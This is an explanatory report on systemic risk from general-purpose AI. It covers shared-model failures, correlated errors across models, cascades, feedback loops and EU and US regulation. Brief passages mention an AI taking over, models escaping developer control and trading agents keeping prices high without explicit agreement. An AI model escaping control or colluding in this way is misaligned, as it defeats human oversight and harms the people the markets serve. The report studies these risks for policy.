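# Systemic risks from general-purpose AI and the case for crisis preparedness

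## What do general-purpose AI, systemic risk and crisis preparedness mean?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can do many tasks, such as writing text, answering medical questions and producing software. A few companies develop the most capable models, and far more organisations build products on top of them. A fault in one model can therefore reach hospitals, banks and public offices that have nothing else in common. Researchers and officials call this danger systemic risk, a term from finance. Many of them also want governments to prepare for when safeguards fail. Crisis preparedness means having plans, legal powers, people, equipment and exercises in place before a crisis, so that those in charge can detect, contain and recover from it.

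### Models and the products built on them

A model is a trained program. Developers feed it large amounts of text, images or other data, and training adjusts its internal numbers (the weights, or parameters) until its outputs come close to what the developers want. A general-purpose AI system is a product that combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, a filter against harmful requests or a connection to the web. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with an interface and other software. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives most organisations a good reason to use another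 developer's model.

Suppose one developer sells access to its model to three customers. A hospital uses the model in a tool that summarises patients' notes, a bank in a tool that reads loan documents, and a software firm in an assistant that writes code. The three products have different users and regulators. The developer then ships an update that makes the model overlook the word "not" in long documents. The hospital's tool turns a warning against penicillin into an instruction to give it, the bank's tool misreads a guarantee, and the software firm's assistant reverses a security check. All three failures happen on the same day, but the organisations have no reason to contact one another.

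This invented case is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, data, a supplier or a weakness. If the software firm then sells its faulty code to the hospital's booking service, a cascade also begins, in which one failure causes others in connected systems. The developer could withdraw its update unless the model were open-weight. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so every copy would keep working as before.

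### Systemic risk, from banks to AI

The idea of systemic risk gained prominence after the Great Depression, and writers on finance formalized it in the 1980s and 1990s (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott wrote one of the definitions that scholars cite most, which describes systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to one of its parts. The model case was the bank runs of the 1930s, when a local bank failed, frightened depositors elsewhere withdrew their money, and banks that might otherwise have survived failed too.

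Later work put more weight on the links between institutions or markets. Hacker and colleagues credit the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz with the refinement that an event sets off a chain of losses among them. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, also explained why markets do not fix the problem on their own. He called it a type of tragedy of the commons, in which each participant keeps the gains from its own risk-taking while much of the danger falls on others, so nobody has enough reason to hold back unless the law provides one. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI, since Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create.

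Size alone does not make a harm systemic in this tradition. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues draw four criteria for AI:

- the scale and scope of the expected damage;
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals;
- the possibility that the harm is irreversible;
- complexity, such as close interconnection, which lets effects cascade and makes them hard to predict.

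The hospital, the bank and the software firm would meet few of these if each noticed its error within the hour. Hospitals across a country would meet more of them if they found they could no longer trust their records and stopped admitting patients, because a function everyone depends on would have broken down.

Writers on AI now use "systemic risk" in two senses. In the sense that comes from finance, a risk is systemic because of how harm spreads through a system, even if the model that starts it is modest. In a newer sense, a risk is systemic because a very powerful model could do very great harm, whether or not one failure leads to another. The EU's AI Act leans towards the newer sense because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, though it also requires that the harm can spread at scale. The code of practice that accompanies the Act specifies four such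 risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues classify such dangers as malicious use or malfunctions. They reserve "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The two they give are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's ability to make their own choices.

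Supporters of crisis preparedness worry about both kinds of risk, but the difference matters for policy because officials need to look in different places. A terrorist who made a pathogen with a model's help could kill many people without any chain of AI products failing, and officials would intervene at the model or the laboratory supplier. An unremarkable model inside a payment network could stop a country's shops from taking money, and testing the model alone might not reveal that risk.

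### Rules for one case at a time

Case-by-case regulation means assessing and controlling one model, one provider or one use at a time. In a conformity check of a medical product, for example, an assessor checks that software for reading X-rays meets the safety requirements for that purpose before a hospital uses it. A pre-release test likewise examines a single model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out that these would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

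Authorities can also fine a single provider or open an investigation that pushes it to change its product. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early investigation of this kind. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator began investigating whether ChatGPT's use of personal data broke EU law. ChatGPT resumed service in Italy within four weeks, after OpenAI changed how it presented its privacy policy to users.

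Rules for single sectors can have real effects quickly, but they examine each use of AI separately. An assessor who checks a hospital's summarising tool does not learn that a bank relies on the same model. Janjeva and colleagues conclude that, because AI is general-purpose, such rules are a "necessary but not sufficient" condition of trustworthy AI, and that governments also need central coordination across sectors. They also point to harms that arise even when no system fails or is misused, because AI gradually changes incentives and the balance of power in important parts of society.

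### Resilience and the phases of an emergency

Resilience concerns the risks that remain after regulation. Bengio and colleagues define it as a society's ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. They illustrate these abilities with AI-assisted cyberattacks. Requiring a second proof of identity at login keeps some attackers out (resist). Dividing a network into segments lets a company isolate the infected part while backup equipment keeps critical operations going (absorb). Offline copies of its data let the company rebuild its machines without paying a ransom (recover). Reports of the attack then help others close the same gap (adapt).

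An incident is an event that causes or nearly causes harm but that ordinary procedures can handle, such as a faulty update that a company's engineers reverse within hours. A crisis exceeds those procedures and needs coordinated national or international action. Most shocks never reach that level. People under pressure tend to argue over whether they are facing an incident or a crisis, so emergency planners prefer to agree beforehand on an escalation threshold, a condition that moves an event to a higher level of response.

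Emergency managers commonly divide their work into four phases, and AI policies fit into them fairly well.

| Phase | Purpose | Examples for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention or mitigation | Make a harmful event less likely or less severe | Conformity checks; pre-release tests; screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences |
| Preparedness | Get ready for events that prevention does not stop | Response plans; emergency powers; exercises; offline backups |
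| Response | Contain the harm while it is happening | Isolating infected networks; ordering a data centre to stop a model; warning the public |
| Recovery | Restore services and repair the damage | Rebuilding from backups; correcting false information; compensating victims |

Case-by-case regulation belongs mainly in the first row, but a duty to report serious incidents also helps the people who must respond to them. The boundaries between phases differ from country to country. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), China's Emergency Response Law combines prevention with preparedness and treats monitoring and early warning as a separate phase. That arrangement has some merit for AI, because officials may at first see only an unexplained outage or a wave of fraud.

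The meaning of "preparedness" varies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, uses it for the ability to detect, prevent and respond to threats, so it includes prevention. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* goes further and applies it to measures that make catastrophes less likely, which most emergency managers would call prevention. On a narrower definition, preparedness begins where prevention is assumed to have failed. The disagreement between regulation and preparedness looks much smaller on the wider definitions. "Capability" can also be confusing, because it can mean a task that a model can perform or, in "response capability", something a government can do in a crisis.

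### The argument, step by step

Supporters of crisis preparedness make their case in different orders and with different emphases. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Many organisations depend on the same few general-purpose AI models, so one failure or misuse can harm many of them together and spread through the systems that connect them.
2. Case-by-case regulation misses part of this risk, because some of the danger lies in the connections between products that each pass their own checks.
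3. Models and their uses change faster than governments can write, test and revise rules for them.
4. Prevention will therefore sometimes fail, and some of the failures will be crises rather than incidents.
5. Plans, powers and exercises that exist beforehand reduce the harm of a crisis by more than improvisation does.
6. Governments and companies have too few of these today, and they can choose useful ones even though nobody can list the crises to come.
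7. Preparing does not weaken prevention, or invite the abuse of emergency powers, so badly that the gain disappears.

**Conclusion:** governments should build crisis preparedness alongside case-by-case regulation.

Bengio and colleagues expect that the measures developers and regulators now use will "likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents". Whether such an incident becomes a crisis depends on shared models and on the links between their users. If failures stayed small and separate, ordinary incident handling would be enough, and there would be little need for crisis preparedness.

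The claim about speed rests on what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Preparedness appeals to many people because it seems to make this choice easier. A hospital that can work for a week without its AI tools is better off no matter which model fails or why. It is less clear whether the same holds for more ambitious preparations. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms in particular, so supporters have to rely on experience from pandemics, banking and cybersecurity.

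The last premise is the most open to criticism. Staff and money used for crisis plans are not available for testing models. A minister who believes that the country can cope with a failure may tolerate a higher chance of one. And a government with the power to shut down a data centre in an emergency could also use that power when there is no emergency.

The usual conclusion is that policy should include regulation but not rely on it alone, and some supporters of this view want much more regulation than exists now. Janjeva and colleagues say the primary goal of policy should be to prevent harm as early as possible, with resilience to limit the damage when harm occurs anyway. They also ask the UK government to explore licensing and liability for developers. This conclusion is easy to accept but doesn't settle much, because most of the practical disagreement is about how to divide money, staff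 and legal authority between prevention and resilience.

### How the argument took shape

Janjeva and colleagues published their work in August 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit, as a joint briefing from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. It described the UK as "inadequately resilient" to AI risks, but the nine recommendations in its summary covered matters such as reporting, audits, standards and incentives, and none was an emergency plan. In July 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness* considered what a government could do during an emergency, such as locating the major data centres and shutting one down quickly, and drew on counter-terrorism, pandemic planning and cybersecurity. That September, an international group of experts, including Andrew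 Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, called on governments to establish institutions for AI emergency preparedness. In March 2026, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, applied the idea to diplomacy. It argued that the response to a crisis could bring rapid and binding international rules if those involved were well prepared, though it did not call a crisis desirable. On this view, preparedness could lead to regulation as well as supplement it. By August 2026, the subject had moved close to ordinary civil-emergency planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites the UK Covid-19 inquiry's report on national preparedness and an American list of target capabilities for emergencies alongside the literature on AI risk.

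## What makes a risk systemic rather than a fault in one system?

Most faults in AI products don't spread. For example, a shop's chatbot might quote the wrong refund, and an engineer corrects it after a customer complains. The argument for crisis preparedness depends on faults that reach many organisations or add up over time. This can happen through a defect in a model that many organisations share, similar mistakes in different models, cascades, feedback loops, or the slow accumulation of small harms. Researchers have measured similar mistakes across models fairly well, but for cascades and slow accumulation they have mostly arguments, analogies and scenarios.

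### One defect, many organisations

Cost gives both developers and their customers a reason to share models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can justify the expense of a large model only if it is used repeatedly. A defect in a shared model can look different in different products. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that models that misbehave in one setting, such as by writing insecure code, tend to misbehave in unrelated ones, such as by giving malicious advice. A software firm and a telephone helpline might therefore report different problems with the same cause, and it could take days for anyone to connect them.

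Suppose 1,000 organisations each face a 1% chance that their AI tool fails on a given day. If each has its own tool and the failures are independent, 10 fail on an average day, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 3. More than 30 would fail on the same day less than once in a million days. Now suppose that all 1,000 tools run on one model, so that they all fail on one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 99.

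Real cases lie between these extremes. Let N be the number of organisations, p the chance that any one of them fails, and r the correlation between the failures of any two, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part outside the square brackets is the variance for independent organisations. The part with r comes from pairs of organisations, and 1,000 organisations make almost 500,000 pairs, so even a weak correlation has a large effect.

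| Correlation between any two failures (r) | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, though an analyst would probably dismiss it as noise. No single organisation could detect the correlation from its own records, because its tool fails on one day in a hundred in every row of the table.

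The average number of failures stays the same, but the harm probably increases. If ten hospitals lose their records system, ambulances can take patients elsewhere, but not if every hospital loses it. Sharing a model does have one advantage in such a case, because the developer can restore everyone with a single repair, while a thousand unrelated faults would need a thousand repairs. Whether this makes up for the larger shock depends on how quickly the developer finds the fault and whether the organisations can keep working by hand until then.

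Published figures on the concentration of AI deployments tend to be old and partial. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen job applicants' résumés. Bommasani and colleagues reported that users had downloaded BERT, an early language model, 24 million times in one month, and that hundreds of applications ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. But download counts are weak evidence of how people use a model, and the résumé figure covers a service for a single task. An official could not use either to work out how many hospitals would lose an essential function if one general-purpose model failed.

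### Different models, similar mistakes

Spreading the risk over several models from different developers works only if the models fail at different times and in different ways, and there is good evidence that they often don't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even if their developers and designs differed, so the models that organisations most want to buy may have the least independent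 errors.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting to people too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this in a test of 38 models, including GPT-5.6. For each pair, they used the behaviour of the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, and counted only the shared failure beyond what that would predict. They also measured how similar the two models' writing was by how much a file-compression program gained from compressing their texts together. On a scale from 0 (no more shared failure than chance) to 1 (the most possible), the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and those with the least similar scored 0.086.

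Choosing dissimilar models halved the excess but did not remove it. The relationship was fairly weak (a rank correlation of about −0.2, after allowing for how capable the models were and how similar their answers were in meaning), although it had the same sign on all ten sets of questions. The correction may also understate the problem, because it treats a mistake that every model makes as a tempting answer and leaves it out of the count.

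Combining several models' answers can achieve little when the models make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors on the same questions correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7. Averaging across the models did not reduce their bias at all, though it would have reduced it almost fourfold if the errors had been independent. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than the rest, so an organisation that splits its contracts between developers may gain little protection against this kind of error.

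Models don't always fail in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. They all chose the same wrong answer to some of these questions, but different wrong answers to others. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for programming: four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with a particular timeout fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them. This seems to conflict with the finding that accurate models make more similar errors. Both could be true if better models stop making simple mistakes but make the same mistakes on difficult problems, though the evidence doesn't show whether they do.

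None of these studies measures the r in the formula. They count wrong answers in tests, and a bank's staff may catch a wrong answer before it does harm. Still, even a correlation of 0.01 matters among 1,000 organisations, so it would be unwise to assume that different models fail independently.

Researchers disagree more about whether this kind of uniformity, which they call algorithmic monoculture, is bad overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even without a sudden shock, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. Roughly speaking, when employers judge independently, one can spot a good applicant whom another missed.

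Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. But random ranking would also leave fewer people without interviews than perfect judges would. Twenty perfect judges who wanted the same qualities would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants would get no interviews.

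Manish Raghavan has since become more doubtful about some objections to monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they warn against a quick analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy the only crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work on matching markets in which monoculture even helps applicants identify viable matches, though outcomes vary more for high-risk individuals.

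These doubts are reasonable for hiring but apply only partly to essential services. A job that one applicant doesn't get usually goes to someone else, but when hospitals' tools fail together, their patients miss treatment that nobody else receives, so the farming analogy fits rather better.

### Cascades

In the cases so far, failures happen side by side, without one causing another. Students of complex systems have studied cascades for decades in power grids, markets and epidemics. A complex system, in Herbert Simon's classic account, has many parts that interact in such a way that knowing each part is not enough to infer how the whole will behave. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI and its surroundings share several properties of such systems:

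- inputs such as computing power grow exponentially (nonlinear growth);
- new abilities or patterns appear that nobody designed and few predicted (emergence);
- outputs return as inputs (feedback loops);
- damage in one place spreads to others (cascades);
- very large harms are rare but possible (tail risks).

They give the example of a power cut that disables the internet, which then causes further power cuts. Something similar could happen if a water company used an AI system to control the plants that supply a data centre's cooling water. If the AI system malfunctioned, the data centre might have to shut down, stopping every service that runs there, perhaps including the water company's own.

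A small calculation shows how the damage depends on the connections. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One failure then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 20 when R is 0.95. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until no organisations are left to affect. A few extra connections can do a lot of damage when R is near 1, since a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total. Cutting connections can reduce the total by as much.

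Experience is a poor guide to cascades of this kind. If the number of further failures that each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of cascades with an R of 0.9 stop at the first failure. The average cascade has 10 failures in total, with a standard deviation of about 30. A grid operator might deal with many minor faults, conclude that the network is robust, and then lose a whole region to a fault that began in the same way. The calculation is greatly simplified, because real networks have hubs whose failure matters far more than that of an ordinary member. It also does not establish the value of R, which is still largely guesswork for AI failures.

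*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical scenarios in an electricity grid and a social welfare system that use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with little supervision. In the grid, agents that trade electricity imitate one another and make prices unstable, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In the welfare system, interacting agents end up scoring citizens although nobody set out to build a scoring system. Each agent might pass its own tests, because the harm comes from the interaction. These scenarios show that the mechanisms are plausible, but not how likely they are.

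Connections are also hard to see from any one position. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) follows the supply chain from the developer of a model, through the companies that adapt it, to the firm that uses it and the person its actions affect. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the firm using it may not know about those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so nobody could have found them earlier in the chain. Agents can also bring in other AI systems while they work, so a firm may come to depend on a supplier that none of its staff chose.

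### Feedback loops

An effect can cascade from one system to the next, or it can return to the system where it began, forming a feedback loop. Kolt and colleagues illustrate such a loop with algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers rely on the predictions, which influence actual prices, and those prices become the data for the next prediction.

Suppose that a valuation tool prices homes 2% too high, and that its influence on the market raises actual prices by half of any overvaluation. The next version of the tool learns from prices that are already 1% too high and adds its own 2%, making its valuations 3% too high. The version after that is 3.5% too high, and the error settles at 4%. If actual prices rose by nine-tenths of any overvaluation, the error would settle at 20%. The arithmetic is the same as for a cascade, with the fraction of the overvaluation that passes into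 prices in place of R. An inspector who compared the tool with current prices would underestimate its error, because those prices had already moved towards its valuations.

Police forces can create a similar loop. If a force sends more patrols where a model predicts crime, officers will record more crime there, and the records will appear to confirm the prediction. Hacker and colleagues use predictive policing as an example of how AI can entrench past discrimination in an institution.

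General-purpose models may form larger feedback loops, because developers train them on web text and a growing share of that text was written by earlier models. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a legal model with a bias against consumers could pass that bias to its successors, which might then intensify it. The evidence for a general decline in quality is mixed. Training on AI-generated text sometimes makes models worse, but developers have also used it to build some of their best reasoning models.

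A loop in safety testing would be more worrying. Developers increasingly use one model to assess another, and the assessment is too generous when both models make the same errors. When Kim and colleagues had models judge one another's answers, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same provider. An error that both developers and their testing models miss could therefore persist through several generations of models before anyone else noticed it.

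### Slow accumulation

The mechanisms above can all produce a sudden emergency, but harm can also build up without one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two paths to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the decisive path, the catastrophe is caused by an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust over time, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

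People might start ignoring messages from their banks because of AI-written fraud and doubting official announcements because of forged videos, while companies dismiss the staff who know how to work without AI. Each change would be unwelcome but bearable on its own. If a cyberattack then disabled payments for a week, however, the government might be unable to persuade people that their savings were safe. In the cascade example's terms, each earlier harm would have raised R slightly. If large shocks are rare, R could rise from 0.5 to 0.95 without anyone noticing, and a shock of the usual size would then cause ten times as much damage as before.

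Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence over society without any triggering event. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. AI that replaces people weakens both this control and this dependence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and the winners can spend some of their profits on influencing politics and public opinion. People could grow richer while this happens, which would make the loss of influence harder to notice.

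This argument starts from a sound premise. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US national output for over a century, so a large fall would be new. The later steps are more speculative, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that their work and Kasirzadeh's both assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a big assumption, because AI companies need electricity, investors and paying customers, which a society in serious trouble may not provide. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so her hypothesis is difficult to test before it is too late.

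Kasirzadeh's path ends in a shock, which emergency planners can prepare for even if its causes are decades old. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, has no obvious day on which to declare an emergency, so if it is a real danger, the remedies have to come mostly from ordinary politics, such as tax law and labour policy.

### Telling systemic risks from large ones

Hacker and colleagues try to limit the term "systemic", which might otherwise seem to cover almost any serious harm from AI because there are so many mechanisms. They combine four criteria derived from earlier research (scale, collective harm, possible irreversibility and complexity) with four levels at which a risk can arise.

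| Level | How harm arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | Many services depend on the same model | Biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation together |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together | Financial institutions' models react alike and make markets more volatile |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or reinforces a model's outputs | The chatbot Grok produces sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X |
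| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | Predictive policing directs patrols according to biased records |

The levels help an investigator decide where to look. Risks can arise at any of them without a frontier model, which is one reason Hacker and colleagues object to the AI Act's focus on the most advanced models.

They test the framework on false statements by AI systems, known as hallucinations. ChatGPT once wrongly linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This was serious for him, but it is not systemic if such cases remain rare. False statements become systemic when they are so common that people stop trusting their sources of information, including court evidence. Correcting individual errors would not restore that trust.

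This distinction works well, but the framework is less successful with other cases. Hacker and colleagues test it on large-scale discrimination and on AI's use of energy and water, and both qualify as systemic risks. The environmental harm may well be vast and irreversible, but a tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre does the same damage as a tonne from a cement works, even when every AI system works perfectly. Because the criteria have no thresholds, a determined analyst could probably fit most large harms to them.

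The academic literature as a whole draws the boundary even more widely. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 once they had removed duplicates. Three researchers read every title and abstract and kept 112 documents for closer inspection, of which 86 met the criteria for the review. From these they compiled 13 categories of systemic risk:

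- loss of control, security and warfare;
- democracy, fundamental rights, discrimination and information;
- the economy and the concentration of power;
- the environment and harms to non-humans;
- failures of governance and irreversible social change.

Uuk and colleagues also listed 50 sources of risk, from biased training data to terrorists' access to AI. The range is broad partly because they used the AI Act's definition of systemic risk rather than the narrower one from finance, and searched for "existential risk" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk". They set out to describe the literature without judging whether any of the risks was plausible, and they call the list a first version based on a rapid review. Much of the literature had not been peer reviewed.

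A list this broad is useful for checking that a government has not overlooked an important harm, but it does little to identify which risks are systemic in the older sense. On a generous count, about ten of the 50 sources concern connections or shared dependence, including algorithmic monoculture, reliance on particular providers and links between networks. Most of the others could cause great harm without any failure spreading. The broader usage is nonetheless becoming common. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes mass unemployment and people's growing dependence on AI among systemic risks because they emerge from AI's place in society and no single actor intends them.

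For emergency planning, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether a failure in one organisation reveals or changes the danger to others. If a bank's own tool misreads loan documents because of a fault in the bank's data, other banks are no worse off. If the fault lies in a model that they all use, the first bank's error shows that the others may make the same one. If the bank stops making payments, it may bring down others even though their tools work. An AI-assisted pathogen would still call for preparation, but it would spread through infection, not through the use of AI. The question is harder to apply to slow harms. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the risks in the literature they reviewed usually resemble climate change more than sudden events, so it is unclear how much of the problem emergency plans can address.

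## What can rules for one model or use at a time achieve, and what do they miss?

Some of the failures described so far begin with a single fault, such as a bad update to a model, which an inspector could in principle find before it spreads. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to look for serious dangers and report serious harm. As of October 2026, only part of this legislation is in effect. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, but its rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August.

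### The AI Act's rules for uses

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk. It lists some of the high-risk uses, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, recruitment and credit decisions. The rest involve AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. The company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name (the provider) must manage its risks, document how it works and test its accuracy and security before selling it. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must monitor it and appoint people to oversee it.

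None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Systems on sale before the new dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption could last a long time, because a bank might use the same product for years while another company updates the model inside it every few months, and lawyers could argue over whether a new model changes the product's design.

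Even when the rules apply, they will treat the tools used by the hospital, the bank and the software firm in the first section's invented case differently, though all three run on one model. The hospital's tool is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. The bank's tool is high-risk if it assesses whether a person can repay a loan, but probably not if it only summarises contracts between companies. The software firm's coding assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses. A fault in the shared model could therefore affect all three products when an assessor had examined only one of them.

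### The AI Act's rules for models

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the Omnibus did not delay, according to the National Law Review. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

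Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens would put it over, though users might not notice the difference.

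The threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the figure before training is complete. It works less well as a measure of danger, because better training methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations, and a model can also become more capable by using extra computation while it answers a question. Training compute also does not indicate how many organisations depend on a model, which is the bigger problem for systemic risk in the older sense. Hacker and colleagues' objection to the Act's focus on frontier models therefore applies here too.

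The Act partly answers this criticism. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its number of business users. The Act's preamble also describes systemic risk more broadly than its definition does. The European Commission's *Recital 110* states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and it includes the risk of a "chain reaction" that affects an entire city or field of activity. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties. To designate a widely used model with unremarkable capabilities, the Commission would still have to show that the model matched the Act's definition, which starts from capabilities.

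Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Code of Practice explains how to do this for the four risks it specifies, which range from weapons of mass destruction to harmful manipulation, and expects providers to look for others. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code is voluntary, although the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but Article 55 still applies to it.

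Formal enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

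The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, more power over products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. With some exceptions, a single supervisor can therefore examine OpenAI's models together with ChatGPT, or Grok together with the social network where its pictures spread. This improves oversight of risks that arise between a model and a platform. It does little for the hospital and the bank, whose tools remain under national authorities because the companies that sold them did not develop the underlying model.

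### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

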